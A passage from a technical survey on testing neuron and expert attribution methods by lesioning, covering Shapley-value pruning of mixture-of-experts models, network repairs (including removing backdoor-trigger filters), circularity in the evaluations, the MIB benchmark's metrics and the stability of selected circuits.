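$$D = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\phi_i^2}{\sum_j \phi_j^2}$$

which is 1 if all $n$ units have Shapley values of the same size and 0 if one unit has all the credit. For the three-unit example it is 0.39. In the digit classifiers, $D$ was higher without a penalty at every network size. A gradual fall in accuracy as an analyst removes top-ranked units can therefore mean that the network spreads its work widely, and not that the ranking is poor.

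Randomly disabling filters during training also makes a network more tolerant of losing them. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet this way, and it kept working after they removed almost half of its filters, starting with the least valuable. Removing the 30 most valuable filters still destroyed its performance.

Weight size is an unreliable guide to a neuron's importance. In digit classifiers with up to about 50 neurons and no weight penalty, Dixit and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's average absolute weight and its Shapley value. The correlation was higher in larger networks. With a weight penalty, it was high at every network size, especially when the penalty was on the sum of absolute weights. Outperforming a selection of large-weight units is therefore a meaningful test of an attribution in a penalised network, but in a small network without a penalty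 it may be little harder than outperforming a random selection.

### Pruning experts by how the router uses them

Engineers also remove low-ranked units to save memory. Zhang (2026), in *SHAPE*, ranks experts for this purpose without lesioning any of them. The method runs the intact model on 25 examples of a task and records which groups of experts the router selects together. The value of expert $i$ is then

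$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_i|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{S}_i} \frac{v(A) - \alpha_i N_i(A)}{|A|}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_i$ contains the recorded groups that include expert $i$, and $v(A)$ is the number of times the router selected exactly the group $A$. $N_i(A)$ is the number of different recorded groups that contain all the other members of $A$, and $\alpha_i$ is a scaling factor that keeps every term nonnegative. An expert scores highly if the router often selects it with partners that appear together in few other groups.

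Zhang describes this as an approximation of the Shapley value. The main difference from MSA is that $v$ measures how often the router uses a group, not how well the model performs with it. An expert can therefore rank high without affecting the answer, so the removal test is the first causal evidence for the ranking.

The table gives the average accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B across seven benchmarks. RAEP and EASY-EP are other pruning methods, which use the experts' outputs or feedback from the task. The last column leaves out GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

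| Ranking | 20% of experts removed | 40% removed | 40% removed, without GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.42 | 28.76 | 32.17 |
| Selection frequency | 72.16 | 57.33 | 63.53 |
| Router weight | 73.43 | 59.29 | 65.41 |
| RAEP | 81.86 | 74.22 | 77.86 |
| EASY-EP | 82.35 | 79.05 | 83.38 |
| SHAPE | 82.43 | 81.31 | 83.58 |
| Intact model | 82.92 | 82.92 | 86.97 |

SHAPE is much better than rankings based on selection frequency or router weight alone. Its lead over EASY-EP comes almost entirely from GPQA-Diamond, where removing 40% of the experts raised accuracy from 58.59% to 67.68%, a gain of 18 correct answers on 198 questions. Without GPQA-Diamond, the lead shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.2.

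Zhang also chose a separate set of experts for each benchmark, so each average covers seven different pruned models. An engineer who needs one model for all seven tasks should expect a larger drop in scores. For another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the paper gives two averages at 40% pruning, 79.02 and 77.53, and the scores on the separate benchmarks average 79.02.

Removing a random 20% of Qwen3's experts lowered its score by more than 30 points, so removing 40 of Mixtral's 256 experts might have done serious damage whichever ones they were. Comparing the top 40 with several random groups of 40 would show how much of Mixtral's collapse was due to the ranking.

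### Repairs

Removal can also improve a network, if the attribution correctly identifies units that cause errors. Shah and colleagues used COAR's coefficients to do this. They took a few target images that they wanted the network to handle differently, and reference images on which its behaviour should stay the same. For each unit they calculated

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T|+\sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}$$

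where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the unit's coefficients over the target images $T$ or the reference images $R$. A strongly negative $\tau_i$ means that the unit lowers the margin on the target images compared with its effect on the others. To raise accuracy on the target images, they zeroed the units with the most negative values and did no further training.

| Problem | Units removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Side effect |
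|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a backdoor trigger | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% | At most 1 point on clean images |
| Worst subgroup of faces in CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% | Overall accuracy down 5% |
| Worst subgroup of birds in Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% | No loss of overall accuracy |

The backdoor test used a ResNet-18 trained on images in which half of the aeroplanes carried a small blue square. The network learned to associate the square with aeroplanes, so adding it to other images caused errors. Ten pairs of images, with and without the square, were enough to choose the 25 filters. On CelebA, the repair used 20 training images from each subgroup. Average accuracy across the subgroups rose from 84% to 90%, although accuracy on the whole test set fell.

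Repairs test a surrogate model more strictly than correlations on held-out lesion sets do, because the analyst chooses the lesions deliberately. They can also show whether an attribution holds for new inputs. Shah and colleagues edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can be misled by words written in a picture. They chose the units to remove using images with artificially added words, and the edit raised accuracy on photographs with real written words from 54% to 86%.

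Ghorbani and Zou repaired a gender classifier by removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values for accuracy on a balanced set of faces. Accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised the average only to 88.7%.

In another experiment, they removed the 16 filters in Inception-v3 that contributed most to an adversarial attack, which makes changes to an image that are too small to see but cause a chosen error. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. But an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack on the network. The attribution therefore identified filters that this attack depended on, but a new attack could use others.

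### The circularity objection

In most of these tests, the analyst estimates the units' values by lesioning them, then checks those values with the same kind of lesion. If the lesion does damage unrelated to what a unit normally does, the unit will rank high and removing it will reduce performance as predicted. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, rescaling the remaining experts' weights causes a collapse, so a removal test that also rescaled them would appear to confirm the experts' inflated values.

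The test is only partly circular, because the test images can be new and the units' individual values do not determine the joint effect of removing a chosen group. An inaccurate ranking can therefore still fail. The circularity matters when someone uses the result to say what a unit does in the working network, but it matters little for repair or pruning, where the lesion is the change the engineer intends to make.

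The comparisons with other methods are also less fair than they look. They judge rankings by lesion damage, which favours rankings based on lesions over those based on weight size or conductance. In *MIB*'s results for GPT-2, for example, attribution patching did far better with matched prompts, which the benchmark also uses in its test, than with means.

Testing with a different lesion from the one used to estimate the values reduces the problem. An analyst who estimated values with mean replacement can test them with matched prompts, or lesion all but the top-ranked units. Keeping only those units shows whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, while removing them shows whether the behaviour depends on them.

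Agreement with a second attribution method is also useful if the two methods do not share an approximation. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the 200 top-ranked connections from two methods, for two language models on ten tasks. The average Jaccard index was 0.42, which means the two lists shared about 118 connections. When the selections were shuffled, 99% of the indices were at most 0.058, so the methods agreed far more than they would by chance, but they still differed on about two-fifths of the list. The paper suggests that several sets of connections may carry out the same behaviour.

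### Networks with known mechanisms

The most independent check is to apply the method to a network whose mechanism is already known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes InterpBench, a collection of such networks. Researchers first write a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler turns the program into transformer weights. The researchers then train a new network to carry out the same computation in the same parts, but with weights more like those of an ordinary model.

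*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) includes a table comparing versions of attribution patching on InterpBench and on ordinary models. Higher scores are better on InterpBench, where the mechanism is known, and lower scores are better on GPT-2.

| Method | Known mechanism | GPT-2, Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 |
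| Optimal constant | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Matched prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Matched prompt, gradients averaged between the two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Matched prompt, gradients averaged between the two activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The large advantage of matched prompts over means in GPT-2 disappears when the results are judged against the known mechanism. This supports the circularity objection, though the difference between 0.73 and 0.78 is too small to show that means are better in general.

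Networks with known mechanisms are a limited test because they are artificial and few. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trained 30 more candidates and kept only the 8 that reproduced their programs well enough. Its literature review found no established way to obtain a provably correct mechanism for an ordinary transformer. A list of the right connections also does not give each one's share of the score. To check Shapley values, an analyst can instead apply the sampling method to a network of about a dozen units and compare the estimates with exact values, calculated by lesioning every possible combination of units.

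### Measuring a selection with *MIB*

*MIB* is a common benchmark for comparing methods on ordinary language models. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks that include the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks the model's connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 50%. At each size it calculates *faithfulness*, which is the margin with only those connections intact, rescaled so that the fully lesioned model scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The results are summarised by *CPR*, the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better), and *CMD*, the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better).

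CPR rewards selections that exceed the full model. Suppose two equally weighted selections have faithfulness values of 0.4 and 1.6. Their average is 1, the same as for two perfect selections, but each is off by 0.6. A method can raise CPR by leaving out units that oppose the right answer, such as copy-suppression heads. CMD penalises exceeding the full model, so it is the better measure for someone who wants to explain what the model does.

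The most recent comparison is in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which presents JuntaLearner, a method that takes interactions into account, and compares it with *Matryoshka attribution*. On *MIB*'s public test data, JuntaLearner did better on CMD but worse on CPR, where most of Matryoshka attribution's lead came from faithfulness above 1.

The shared task that Arad and colleagues describe used private test data, in which the Mary-and-John sentences had names that did not appear in the public data. Three teams entered eight methods for finding connections. The best CPR scores generally came from averaging the rankings of four existing methods, which scored 2.43 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for a strong single method. A score this far above 1 means that, on average, the selected connections produced a much stronger preference than the full model's.

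Another team did especially well on CMD. It resampled the training prompts and discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign, then chose a mixture of connections with positive effects and connections with strong effects of either sign. It scored 0.02 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, while plain attribution patching scored 0.09. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compared RelP with the benchmark's original methods in Llama 3.1 and reported that RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two.

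These differences are often too small to matter. Several methods score between 0.01 and 0.04 on the Mary-and-John task, so the harder tasks are more useful for choosing between them. A good score also does not resolve the circularity objection, because every test uses matched prompts.

Faithfulness can also be misleading for single prompts, because it divides by the change in the full model's behaviour. If the full model's margin changes by 0.01 and the selection's changes by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found one prompt on which the error in faithfulness was 0.267 with 31 connections and around 80 with a larger selection. They traced such extreme values mainly to small denominators. Reporting the difference in margins as well avoids this problem.

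### How much stability to demand

A selection of units can score well and still change when the analysis is repeated. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much selections change for gradient-based methods in GPT-2 small and two versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They drew 100 new samples of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and repeated the whole analysis on each. The average Jaccard index between the resulting selections was 0.561. At that level of overlap, two lists of 20 connections would share about 14.

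Part of the variation comes from the model. Even when Méloux and colleagues patched every connection exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With gradient estimates, the variation was often larger than the average effect. Averaging over many prompts reduces this error, but selecting a fixed number of connections magnifies the error that remains, because small changes move connections into or out of the selection.

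The analyst's choices had an even larger effect. For one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, different versions of the method produced selections whose overlap with a typical selection ranged from 0.086 to 1. On the Mary-and-John task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, but those selections contained only 3 to 12 connections, so a few substitutions could remove most of the overlap. They also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. This failure to reproduce the behaviour is a reason to reject them, whether or not they are stable.

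Better attribution estimates can make the selection of units more stable. Wu and colleagues changed how integrated gradients combines the gradients along the path between two inputs. The usual method averages them and multiplies the result by the activation's total change. Theirs multiplies each step's gradient by the activation's change during that step, then adds the products. Suppose the gradient is 5 in the first step and 1 in the second, and the activation changes by 0 and then by 2. The usual method gives 3 × 2 = 6, although the activation did not change while the gradient was 5. The new method gives 5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Across random subsets of 1,000 prompts, the new method's selections were at least about as stable as the usual method's, and often more stable.

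Even with more accurate estimates, the units selected can depend on how a task is phrased. When Wu and colleagues analysed single prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with selections overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues found more stability under paraphrasing, with an average index of 0.799, but they compared selections made from whole sets of prompts and did not paraphrase the agreement task. Analysts should therefore test each template separately before averaging, and limit their claims to the templates they have tested.

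Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a selection stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples of the prompts. Two lists of 20 units reach that level when they have about 18 units in common. This is a reasonable standard for a published list of important units, and resampling saved scores avoids new lesion runs. Anyone reporting shares should also give a confidence interval for each value, because a list can stay the same while its values change considerably.

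A correct search can still have a low index. In the three-unit example, the smallest working selections are {A, C} and {B, C}. A search that returned each of them half the time would always be right, although their Jaccard index is only 1/3. The Shapley values would be the same in every exact analysis. If the values are stable but the list is not, the analyst should look for units with nearly equal values, lesion them together to test whether they back each other up, and report the backups as a group.
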